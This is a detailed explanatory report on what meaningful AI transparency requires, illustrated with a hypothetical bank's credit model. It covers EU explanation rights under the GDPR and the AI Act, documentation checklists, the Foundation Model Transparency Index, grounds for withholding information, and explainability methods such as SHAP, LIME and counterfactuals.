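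In the recruitment tool studied, no channel led from a candidate's CV to the score. A candidate could therefore learn from the network that the scoring did not use their CV, but not whether a machine had scored them, because the tool sent a minority of candidates to human evaluators and its output did not show which ones.

A stakeholder may be unable to get an answer that exists somewhere in the network. Brännström and colleagues define a role as R = ⟨Q_R, S_R, V_R⟩. Q_R is the set of questions someone in the role can legitimately ask, S_R is what they know about how the process is built, and V_R is the set of actual values they can read, such as the scores in a log. The system is transparent to the role if S_R is enough to answer every question about the structure and V_R is enough to answer every question about particular cases. A loan officer who has read the provider's manual but cannot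 see an applicant's features knows how the process is built but lacks the values needed to answer questions about that applicant's case.

Their rule for partial views is strict. If a loan officer can see six features but knows that a hidden one also affects the score, the officer must not conclude that the six explain the result, because the hidden feature may have overridden them.

Brännström and colleagues drew up 24 questions for five roles in the municipality's hiring process. They graded each question as answerable, partly answerable or blocked, for the existing process and for three ways of adding the tool. The grades differed across the three, even though the tool was the same. If the tool only took in applications and checked basic requirements, a recruiter could still tell whether a candidate met the criteria for the job. If the tool's ranking decided who got an interview, that question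 was blocked for everyone ranked too low, because no recruiter assessed them.

Adding the tool also made some questions easier to answer. Recruiters had kept only informal notes, so someone hearing an appeal could not check whether the official procedure had been followed. Where the tool did the scoring, they could partly check this. After the assessment, the municipality began to log its informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates humans had scored.

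The grades are the researchers' judgments about arrangements that did not yet exist, and one researcher co-owns the firm that carried out the assessment. Still, the method revealed two specific gaps that the organisations could close, which a general demand for more transparency probably would not have done.

### What stakeholders ask for

A bank that fills in the table alone will be guessing what other people want to know. Two studies from 2026 asked people directly, but about generative AI rather than credit.

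In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers, and held a focus group with 20 end-users. All three groups cared most about accurate outputs and the protection of their personal data. Builders were more likely than end-users to want to understand how a system works, and policymakers were more likely than the others to want to know whether AI had produced an output. Only 28% of end-users said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

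The survey listed 13 features, such as source citations, indicators of confidence and independent audits. Respondents rated the importance of each and said whether an AI tool they used offered it. The researchers converted the importance ratings to a 0–100 scale and subtracted the percentage of respondents who said the feature was available. The average gap was about 35 points for end-users and under 20 for builders. Importance ratings and percentages aren't directly comparable, so the size of any one gap means little. The difference between the groups is more informative because they rated importance about equally.

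Availability here means the information people noticed, which may be less than what existed. Only 29% of end-users knew of system cards, developers' documents describing how they built and tested a system, compared with 73% of builders. So part of the end-users' gap may come from public information they never found.

People's questions also changed with the task. When end-users imagined a low-stakes query, 12% put a statement of the system's limits among the three most useful features, compared with 44% for a question about health. When builders had to choose between models instead of judging an output, the share who picked at least one governance feature, such as an audit, rose from 56% to 77%. A list of questions should therefore name the task as well as the role. A loan officer needs different information to decide on one application than to advise the bank on which system to buy.

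The other study concerned multi-agent systems, in which several language models divide up a task and pass messages to one another. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who both build and use them. The interviewees wanted developers to have a record of what each agent knew and did, for tracing errors to their source. They wanted users to have a plain statement of what the system can and cannot do, and compliance staff to have a way to trace where data went. These needs can conflict, since a full log may confuse a user and a simple summary may omit what an auditor needs.

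The sample contained no members of the public and no regulators, so the findings about those groups are what builders believe they need. The interviews are better evidence about timing. The "catch-22" in the paper's title is that transparency matters for long-term trust, but new customers first want proof that a system works. Another participant said that developers usually start to think about transparency when something goes wrong, which is too late to start keeping a log.

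### The right to an explanation

EU law gives people affected by automated decisions a right to some information, whether or not the organisation thinks they need it. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets them ask the organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disputed for years whether this included an explanation of the individual decision.

Only Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached. Article 22(3), which contains the binding safeguards, lists only human intervention, the chance to express a view and the right to contest the decision. The phrase about "logic" also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which cover information that organisations must give without being asked, often before they have decided anything. This suggested that a general description of the system would be enough. But a right to contest a decision is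 of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. Shortly before the EU adopted the AI Act, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, judged that opinion had tilted in favour of a right to an explanation.

The EU's Court of Justice resolved the main point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had explained too little. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

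The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided the company had already done enough, and CK went back to court. An expert appointed by that court thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the company should also supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check all this.

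The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. It first examined the word "meaningful", which is translated differently across the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words mean useful, the Romanian one means relevant, and the Spanish and Polish ones stress importance. The English and German words can also mean that information is easy to understand. The Court held that these senses complement one another, so in EU law "meaningful" includes much of what the five-part definition calls "understandable". It then considered the purpose of the right, which is mainly to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it.

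The Court derived "a genuine right to an explanation" from this. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data so that she can understand which of her data it used. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from this duty. If the result it reported to CK differed from the assessment that led to the refusal, it must explain how it reached that assessment. The bank's letter about debts would fail this test, because changes of address had in fact lowered the score.

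A company cannot comply by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. With only the formula, CK would have had to do the calculation herself to find out what had counted against her. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. The bank might write, "With one change of address instead of two, you would have scored 605, and we lend from 600." The applicant then knows what to do next, but she learns less about whether the bank should be counting her addresses at all, so she may need more information if she wants to contest the decision.

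Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company that claims this must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that the GDPR does not allow Austria's law, which as a rule denied people access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. So if the provider forbids the bank to reveal the model's weights, the bank can ask for protection but cannot decide for itself what to withhold.

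The right applies at least to decisions that a system makes without meaningful human involvement. An earlier ruling, described in the law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, widened this group. In that 2023 case, about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract with someone. A bank whose loan officers simply follow the score probably cannot avoid the duty by having them sign off on each decision.

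### What Article 86 adds

Article 86 of the AI Act applies even when a person had real influence over the decision, because the text published by the European Commission requires only that the deployer made the decision "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk system.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions | automated ones, including a score that someone draws strongly on | any that a deployer takes on the basis of the system's output |
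| Systems | any that process personal data | high-risk systems listed in Annex III, with one exception |
| What the person can ask for | the procedure and principles actually applied to their data | the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
| Effect on the person | legal or similarly significant | the same, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |

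According to *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, the exception concerns safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water or electricity supply.

If the loan officer weighed the applicant's score of 580 against her long history with the bank and then refused her, the GDPR right may not apply, because a person made the decision. Article 86 would require the bank to explain how much the score mattered and what else the officer considered. The "main elements of the decision" would also seem to include the bank's cut-off, which is neither personal data nor part of the model. However, Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR still governs a fully automated refusal.

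Article 86 defines neither "main elements" nor "meaningful". *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European federation of consumer organisations BEUC, argues persuasively that the Court's reading of "meaningful" also applies to Article 86, because the Act uses the same word for the same kind of right. BEUC also argues that an explanation must let people recognise breaches of the Act, such as poor data or a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to the authorities under Article 85. This goes further than the wording of Article 86, since a bank could describe the role of the score and the main elements of its decision without mentioning the data behind the model.

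In January 2026 BEUC called for official guidelines to settle such points. It wanted the guidelines to encourage deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to require any deployer that refuses an explanation to give its reasons within a short deadline.

### Who decides which questions count

If information is meaningful only in relation to someone's questions, whoever chooses the questions controls what is disclosed. The bank could decide that applicants want to know how to improve their chances, answer that well, and never mention that it refuses more people in one district. A fixed list of contents, the same for every reader, would make such omissions harder. Some evidence supports this objection. The Portuguese developers overlooked the people their system rated, and Smith and colleagues found that current practices serve end-users less well than builders, who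 have the most influence over what gets built.

Brännström and colleagues reply that legitimate questions come from rights and duties that exist before anyone installs an AI system. The bank does not decide whether an applicant may contest a refusal or whether a regulator may investigate discrimination, so it does not decide whether they need the relevant facts either. The CJEU reasoned similarly when it derived the content of an explanation from the right to contest a decision. On this reading, "meaningful" restricts the bank more than "appropriate" does, because an outsider can point to a right, the question it raises and the missing answer.

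This reply holds only as far as people have enforceable rights to the information. Brännström and colleagues concede that their model does not determine which questions are legitimate, and report that many deployers struggle to say what their own transparency obligations are. The residents' group that suspects unfair treatment of its district may have no right to the bank's refusal rates, and would then depend on a regulator to ask for them. Enforcement can also be slow. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after CK had won her case in Austria, and it left the final decision to the court in Vienna.

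The bank can reduce the problem by letting applicants and groups such as the residents add questions to its list. It can then publish the list, with a reason for each question it will not or cannot answer. The bank would still have some control over what it discloses, but others could see what it left out and challenge its reasons.

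## Comprehensive: deciding how much to disclose

In practice, a disclosure should count as comprehensive if it contains everything its reader needs for a stated purpose. The writer then knows when to stop, and a critic can compare the contents with the purpose. If a disclosure had to contain everything there is to know about a system, nobody could finish one. The software company would have to include every past loan it used to train the credit model, every discarded version of the formula and every test it ran.

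*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out how much disclosure about training data different purposes require. Someone who wants to avoid products trained on personal data needs only a statement of whether the data contained any. Someone who wants to know whether their own records were used needs to be able to ask about a particular document and get a yes or no. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represents the population needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. Laws tend to have ambitious aims but require only general descriptions of the data, a mismatch the paper calls the "specification gap".

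More detail about the training data doesn't always show whether a model is biased. According to Shen and colleagues, a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can give some records more weight in training. A regulator who wants to know whether the credit model treats recent movers fairly should therefore ask for its error rates before asking for more detail about past loans.

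Tying completeness to a purpose also allows abuse, because an organisation can state a narrow purpose and meet it in full. If the bank says its annual report exists "to describe how we use automated scoring", the report can be complete without including any error rates. One safeguard is to derive the purpose from the reader's rights and duties. Another is to start from a checklist that someone else wrote and explain each departure from it.

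### The available checklists

The broadest checklist is ISO/IEC 12792, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), which sorts information into four levels.

| Level | Example item | What it might cover in the loan case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | labour practices | who prepared the records of past loans, and on what terms |
| System | precluded uses | a ban on using the score to choose tenants |
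| Model | features extracted from input data | the ratio of debt to income |
| Dataset | data biases and limitations | the small number of recent movers among past borrowers |

The taxonomy helps writers notice subjects they have forgotten. For example, its system-level items include a comparison with alternatives, which few banks would think to make. But Serwano described the draft as a starting point for further work, and the draft leaves some subjects to other standards. ISO/IEC mention concept drift, a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and what it predicts, but don't analyse it in detail. A recession could cause this drift by making a once-safe level of debt risky, so the software company should add concept drift to its list.

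Article 13(3) of the AI Act lists the minimum contents of a high-risk system's instructions. This list is narrower, and it is compulsory once it applies. The table gives the full list, with examples from the loan case.

| Required content | Example from the credit model's manual | Condition in the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider's identity and contact details | the software company's address | none |
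| Intended purpose | scoring applicants for consumer loans | none |
| Tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what could affect them | 92% of past borrowers judged correctly | none |
| Foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | loan officers who treat the score as final | none |
| Ability to provide information that explains the output | a list of the features that lowered a score | "where applicable" |
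| Performance for particular groups | the error rate for recent movers | "when appropriate" |
| Input specifications and other relevant information on the data | whether income means before or after tax | "when appropriate" |
| Information for interpreting the output | the chance of default that a score of 580 represents | "where applicable" |
| Changes the provider planned in advance | retraining every January | "if any" |
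| Human oversight measures | how an officer overrules the score | none |
| Computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance | a software update every three months | none |
| Ways to collect, store and interpret logs | where the system keeps each day's scores | "where relevant" |

A provider that omits a conditional item should record why it judged the item inapplicable, because readers otherwise can't tell whether the omission was deliberate.

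### General-purpose models and their cards

If the bank added a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, the chatbot would probably run on a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Researchers often call these foundation models. Article 53 of the Act requires their developers to write technical documentation for the authorities, covering matters such as training, testing and evaluation results. Developers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Those who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from both duties unless the model poses systemic risk as the Act defines it.

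Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for these models to show compliance. Its transparency chapter contains a standard form that marks each item with its intended recipient. The code encourages developers to consider publishing their answers but does not require it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) counted seven full signatories among the 13 major developers it studied. One of the project's leaders also helped write the code.

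Article 53 separately requires a public summary of the training data. The European Commission's template for it, published in July 2025, is organised largely by how the developer got the data, for example from public datasets, web crawling, licences or users. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who do not comply.

Model cards and system cards are older and less formal. A model card is a short document on a model's purpose, test results and limits, and a system card extends this to the product around the model, including its safeguards. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes an index for scoring AI producers, lists what the cards should provide between them, including intended and unsafe uses, sources and licences of training data, test methods, results for subgroups "where measured", and a dated history of incidents or changes. The index gives no credit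 for marketing material. In practice, Wan and colleagues found that model cards and technical reports generally lacked essential information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

Much of this documentation never reaches the public.

| Document | Recipient |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions for a high-risk system | deployers |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | authorities, and any outside body that certifies the system |
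| Technical documentation of a general-purpose model | the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for companies building on a general-purpose model | those companies |
| Summary of training data | the public |
| Model card or system card | usually the public, mostly at the developer's choice |

Article 53 does not require the credit model's maker to publish a training-data summary, because the credit model is not a general-purpose model. The loan applicant could therefore see none of these documents, even if the software company wrote every one the law requires. Anyone who claims that a system is "fully documented" should always say who can read the documents.

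### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known attempt to measure completeness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have run since 2023. It consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. One indicator is whether the developer discloses the size of its training data, and another is whether it discloses its five largest government contracts.

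Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. They resolved their disagreements by discussion, then sent each company its results and invited corrections, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. Seven of the 13 companies had prepared reports for the researchers. For the other six, the team searched public documents with the help of an AI agent.

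| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (BigCode) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) |

The averages are a poor guide to the trend. For the 2024 edition, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues asked developers to submit their own reports, which disclosed new information on about 17 indicators per company (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, 2024). In 2025 the researchers replaced 55 indicators and reworked 36, making several stricter. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), also reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports that year, compared with 74% in 2024.

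Questions that stayed the same give better evidence of a decline in disclosure. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, but gave no figure for its newer model in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Small differences between companies' totals mean much less, because the 2025 paper gives two different totals for both Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31).

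Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% on how people use their models, 26% on computing power and 29% on the models' impact. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when they released the model. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

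### What counting items misses

EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models, criticised the first edition of the Index in an October 2023 post, arguing that it rewarded paperwork. GPT-4 had received half the points for "Methods" and "Model Basics" although, in the critics' view, OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it built the model. Releasing the training data and the model's weights earned only 3 points out of 100. The post also argued that a large company could hire staff to write something under every heading, while a small research project with no users would lose points for lacking a policy on banning them. The critics had a stake in the matter because they or their institutions had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open model in the Index.

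The researchers have since answered part of this criticism. A company once earned a point for almost any description of its model's capabilities, even "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. It also has to publish a test's code and prompts to claim that outsiders can reproduce it. But open weights are still only one of 100 indicators. The researchers also award points to a developer that says it lacks some information and names whoever has it. This is fair to a company that rents its computers and doesn't know how much electricity they used, but readers still don't learn the figure.

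Counting answers also doesn't show whether they are true. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures with American food labels, which inspired many of them. When the US food regulator tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The regulator later stopped random sampling. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checks on an organisation's documents and procedures from tests of the system. For the bank, a document check would confirm that the manual states an accuracy figure, and a system test would run the model on past loans to see whether the figure is right.

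A checklist score can mislead even if every answer is true. Suppose a consumer group scores the software company's manual against a list of 20 items. The manual contains 18 of them, and the company advertises a score of 90%, but the two missing items are the error rates by group and the date of the last retraining.

The manual gives an overall error rate of 8%, measured on past borrowers. One borrower in ten had recently moved house. The model misjudged 26% of these people and 6% of everyone else, which averages out at 8%:

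0.1 × 26% + 0.9 × 6% = 8%

A loan officer who knows only the average will trust a recent mover's score far too much. If the company last trained the model before a sharp rise in interest rates, the 8% may also be out of date for everyone, and the officer cannot tell.

Perhaps four of the 20 items are essential for deciding how far to trust a score: the intended purpose, the overall error rate, the error rates by group and the retraining date. The manual omits the last two, so it scores 50% here. A rival's manual with 12 of the 20 items, including all four essential ones, would score 60% overall but be more useful to the officer. The consumer group should treat essential items as conditions that a manual must meet, and print the missing items next to the total. Either omission might not breach Article 13(3), which requires performance by group only "when appropriate" and does not name the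 date of the last retraining.

Deciding which items are essential is a judgment that the people affected can help make. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), participants rated possible indicators for AI in medicine. Human review of decisions ranked highest, with 84% calling it essential, compared with 68% for documentation of the training data. The researchers cut 26 candidate indicators to 18, then restored two because those topics kept coming up in discussion. A list that isn't revised after discussion with its readers will probably have similar gaps.

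Marking disclosures on a finer scale also helps. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines what three leading developers disclose about monitoring their models' chain of thought, the step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer. It marks each disclosure as full, partial or not reported. A developer typically gets a partial mark if it reports on only one area or method, or provides a summary instead of the raw data. Under this scheme, a credit manual that described accuracy as "slightly lower for some groups" would get a lower mark than one that gave the figures. The paper also found that Anthropic defined some of its measures differently from the other developers, so their figures may not be comparable even where both disclosures get full marks.

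Software can do some of the searching. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes a system in which several language models extract documentation from scattered public sources and assess its completeness by consensus. The paper argues that transparency depends on what people can find and verify, so the system needs no cooperation from developers. In the 2025 Index, the AI agent found information on 8 to 17 indicators per company that the human team had missed. It also returned material that only looked relevant, and experts had to check what it found.

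### Grounds for withholding information

Organisations commonly cite trade secrets, security and privacy as reasons to withhold information, and each is sometimes a good reason. ISO/IEC 12792 has a clause on such constraints, but the five-part definition does not.

The case for trade secrets is that companies would have less reason to do research if rivals could copy an expensive model without paying for the work behind it. Google told the Index's researchers that exact figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's architecture and data, could reveal its approach to competitors. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business, although IBM may have less to lose than a company whose main advantage is a costly frontier model. Anthropic's response was less informative than Google's. It gave the same general sentence about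 proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators, so a reader can't judge whether each item needs protection. In the loan case, the software company can reasonably keep the model's weights secret, but it can't use the same argument to hide which of the applicant's data counted against her, since the Court of Justice leaves that decision to an authority or a court.

Security is a reason to limit disclosure because some readers are adversaries, such as fraudsters who would tailor an application to the model. Google fears that details of its training data would help people plant harmful material in it. But the danger depends on the level of detail. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index described how they protect their models' weights from theft, including Google and Anthropic, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Similarly, the bank could tell applicants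 that it checks for false income claims without explaining how.

Privacy is the strongest reason not to publish raw data. The credit model's training records contain the debts and defaults of real people, who did not agree to publication. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold statistics, although a table can expose someone if a group is very small. If only two people in a village borrowed from the bank and the table shows that both defaulted, their neighbours will know who they are. The bank can prevent this by merging small groups. A demand for completeness can also create a privacy problem. EleutherAI pointed out that the makers of BLOOM-Z, which anyone could download, would have had to monitor its users to answer some of the Index's questions about use.

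Companies may also withhold information to avoid liability, which is harder to justify. Shen and colleagues note that disclosing copyrighted material in training data can invite lawsuits. California's law on training-data disclosure, AB 2013, will probably be enforced through penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so a developer may find it cheaper to break the law than to give copyright holders evidence. If fear of liability justified withholding information, the bank could withhold its error rates by group precisely because they showed discrimination.

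The usual remedy is to give different readers different levels of access. Shen and colleagues distinguish between a written description of the data, answers about whether it contains a particular record, access to a sample, and access to the whole dataset. The software company could publish the description, let past borrowers ask whether it had used their records, and show the full dataset to an auditor bound to secrecy. Someone needs the higher levels because it is very hard to verify a description of training data from the finished model alone.

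However, tiered access may not be enough to earn public trust. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues that private disclosure alone can't create that trust, and warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private recipients. An auditor's access is therefore most useful if the auditor may publish conclusions that the company can't rewrite. In the loan case, the auditor would keep the borrowers' records confidential and publish the model's error rate for recent movers. The bank and the software company could also publish a list of everything they withheld, with the reason for each item and who has seen it.

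## What explainability methods can supply for scoring models

Explainability methods compute information that a bank has to disclose but does not already have on record, such as the reasons for one applicant's score. Different methods extract different information from the same model, so a bank can run a method correctly and still not answer the applicant's question.

An invented model, smaller than the bank's and with its own cut-off, shows the differences. It has three yes-or-no features, so there are eight possible kinds of applicant. A reference applicant with adequate income, low debt and no missed payments scores 700, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 620. Low income lowers the score by 30 points, high debt by 40 and a missed payment by 50. Low income and high debt together lower it by a further 20, because borrowers with both problems defaulted more often than the separate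 penalties account for.

| Low income | High debt | Missed payment | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | no | 700 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 670 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 660 | approve |
| no | no | yes | 650 | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 620 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 610 | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 610 | refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 560 | refuse |

The loan applicant has all three problems, so she scores 700 − 30 − 40 − 50 − 20 = 560, and the bank refuses her.

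### Models simple enough to read

The starting score and the four penalties make up the whole model, so anyone who has them can work out any applicant's score. Credit scoring long relied on models this simple because they were easy to interpret and validate and suited regulators, according to *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026). These were usually logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, or decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) describes newer methods that learn short scorecards with whole-number points directly from data.

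Several stakeholders can use a readable model to answer their questions. The loan officer can see that a missed payment lowers the score by 50 points regardless of the applicant's other details. A regulator can see that the model does not use the applicant's district, but would need the bank's refusal rates to tell whether the income and debt penalties fall mostly on one district anyway. ISO/IEC TS 6254 notes that a model with millions of parameters is usually not readable in this sense, even if people can inspect every parameter.

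### Shapley values

When a model is too complex to read, a bank can ask how much each feature contributed to one score. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a group among its players. For a scoring model, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and some starting score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP on them. The value for feature *i* is

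φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and S is any group of them that leaves out *i*. In the simplest version, v(S) is the score of someone who has the applicant's values for the features in S and the reference values for the rest. The second bracket is therefore the change in score when feature *i* joins the group. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

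This means adding the three problems to the reference applicant one at a time, in all six possible orders, and averaging how much each problem lowers the score. Low income lowers it by 30 points if added before high debt and by 50 if added after, because the extra 20-point deduction for having both then applies. Each case occurs in three of the six orders. High debt likewise lowers the score by 40 or 60 points, and the missed payment always lowers it by 50.

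- Income: (3 × −30 + 3 × −50) / 6 = −40
- Debt: (3 × −40 + 3 × −60) / 6 = −50
- Missed payment: (6 × −50) / 6 = −50

The three values add up to −140, the difference between 700 and 560. The Shapley method splits the extra 20 points equally between income and debt.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way to divide a score into a sum of feature effects that has three properties they considered desirable. The effects add up to the actual score, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's effect never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the result is unique only after someone has chosen v, the function that assigns a score to each subset of features, and that this choice matters. SHAP normally compares the applicant's score with the average score for a set of other people. To simplify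 the calculation, it often also assumes that the features are independent, which can mean scoring combinations that hardly occur, such as a very low income with a very large mortgage.

The choice of comparison can change the explanation. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with someone who also has a low income and a missed payment but has low debt and scores 620. The Shapley values are now −60 for debt and zero for the other two features, although the model and the applicant are the same. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Dervovic and Long, 2021) uses counterfactuals to choose the comparison group, so that the values are more helpful to people who want a better outcome. A bank that discloses Shapley values should therefore name the group it compared the applicant with.

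Once the comparison is stated, Shapley values show why the applicant's score was lower than the scores of those she is compared with. She learns that the missed payment counted against her, and she can object if her records show that she paid on time. Averaging the size of the values over many applicants also shows a regulator which features matter most overall. The exact calculation requires a lot of computation because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, from 8 for three features to over a billion for thirty, so SHAP usually relies on approximations.

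### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single case. "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any model the user can run. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. LIME creates many altered versions of the applicant, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to versions that resemble her. It then fits a short weighted sum of features to the results, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. Formally, it chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

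L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where *f* is the model to be explained, πₓ is the weight given to versions near the applicant *x*, L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* there, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

LIME's answer depends on which applicants count as near. If it gives all eight kinds of applicant the same weight, the best fit is −40 for income, −50 for debt and −50 for the missed payment, the same as the Shapley values. If it uses only the applicant and the three people who differ from her in one feature, the fit is −50, −60 and −50. This second fit describes the model well only close to her. It correctly gives the effect of changing any one of her features, but its effects add up to −160, so it predicts a score of 720 for the reference applicant instead of 700.

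*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, notes that LIME's explanations are unstable from one run to the next. This is a serious fault in a letter explaining a credit decision, since an applicant who asks twice could get two different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier thought LIME fairly robust to the randomness in its sampling, because it gives little weight to samples far from the case being explained.

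This problem is smaller for a developer who can run LIME many times to look for errors. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training data. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism group.

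### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change would have led to a different decision. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and argued that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

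To find a counterfactual, a program leaves the model alone and searches for an altered applicant *x′* who gets the desired score *y′* while staying as close as possible to the real applicant *x*. It minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. The second term, *d*, measures the distance between the two applicants.

In the invented model, the bank can simply try each change:

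| Change | New score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the high debt | 700 − 30 − 50 = 620 | approve |
| Remove the missed payment | 700 − 30 − 40 − 20 = 610 | refuse |
| Remove the low income | 700 − 40 − 50 = 610 | refuse |

Debt and the missed payment have the same Shapley value, −50, but the applicant would get the loan if her debt were low and would still be refused if she had never missed a payment. The outcomes differ because lowering the debt also removes the extra 20-point penalty, half of which the Shapley values attribute to her income. Even someone reading the model directly could misjudge which change would help, because the missed payment has the largest single penalty on the list.

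The Shapley values in this example at least correctly show that each problem lowers the score. With more complicated models they can fail to show even that, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Suppose a model uses only the number of credit cards a person has. Someone with two cards scores 650, and the applicant, with five, scores 600. With that person as the baseline, the applicant's Shapley value is −50 whether somebody with four cards would score 620 or 590, so she cannot learn from it whether closing one card would raise her score.

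The theorem covers any method whose values add up to the whole difference in score and which treats features separately when they do not interact. If the model can take sufficiently varied shapes, as most neural networks can, such a method may do no better than random guessing at predicting whether raising or lowering a feature will help. Bilodeau and colleagues then tested neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but they also often failed, and nobody could know in advance which would work. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs to answer it, as in the table of changes above.

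One problem with counterfactuals is that they depend on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With a crude distance measure, one counterfactual required an earlier grade average of −1.6. They got sensible answers by dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies, which also favours changing few features. For Black students, the counterfactuals included being white. No student could act on this, but it showed that the network's predictions depended on race, which would matter a great deal to a regulator.

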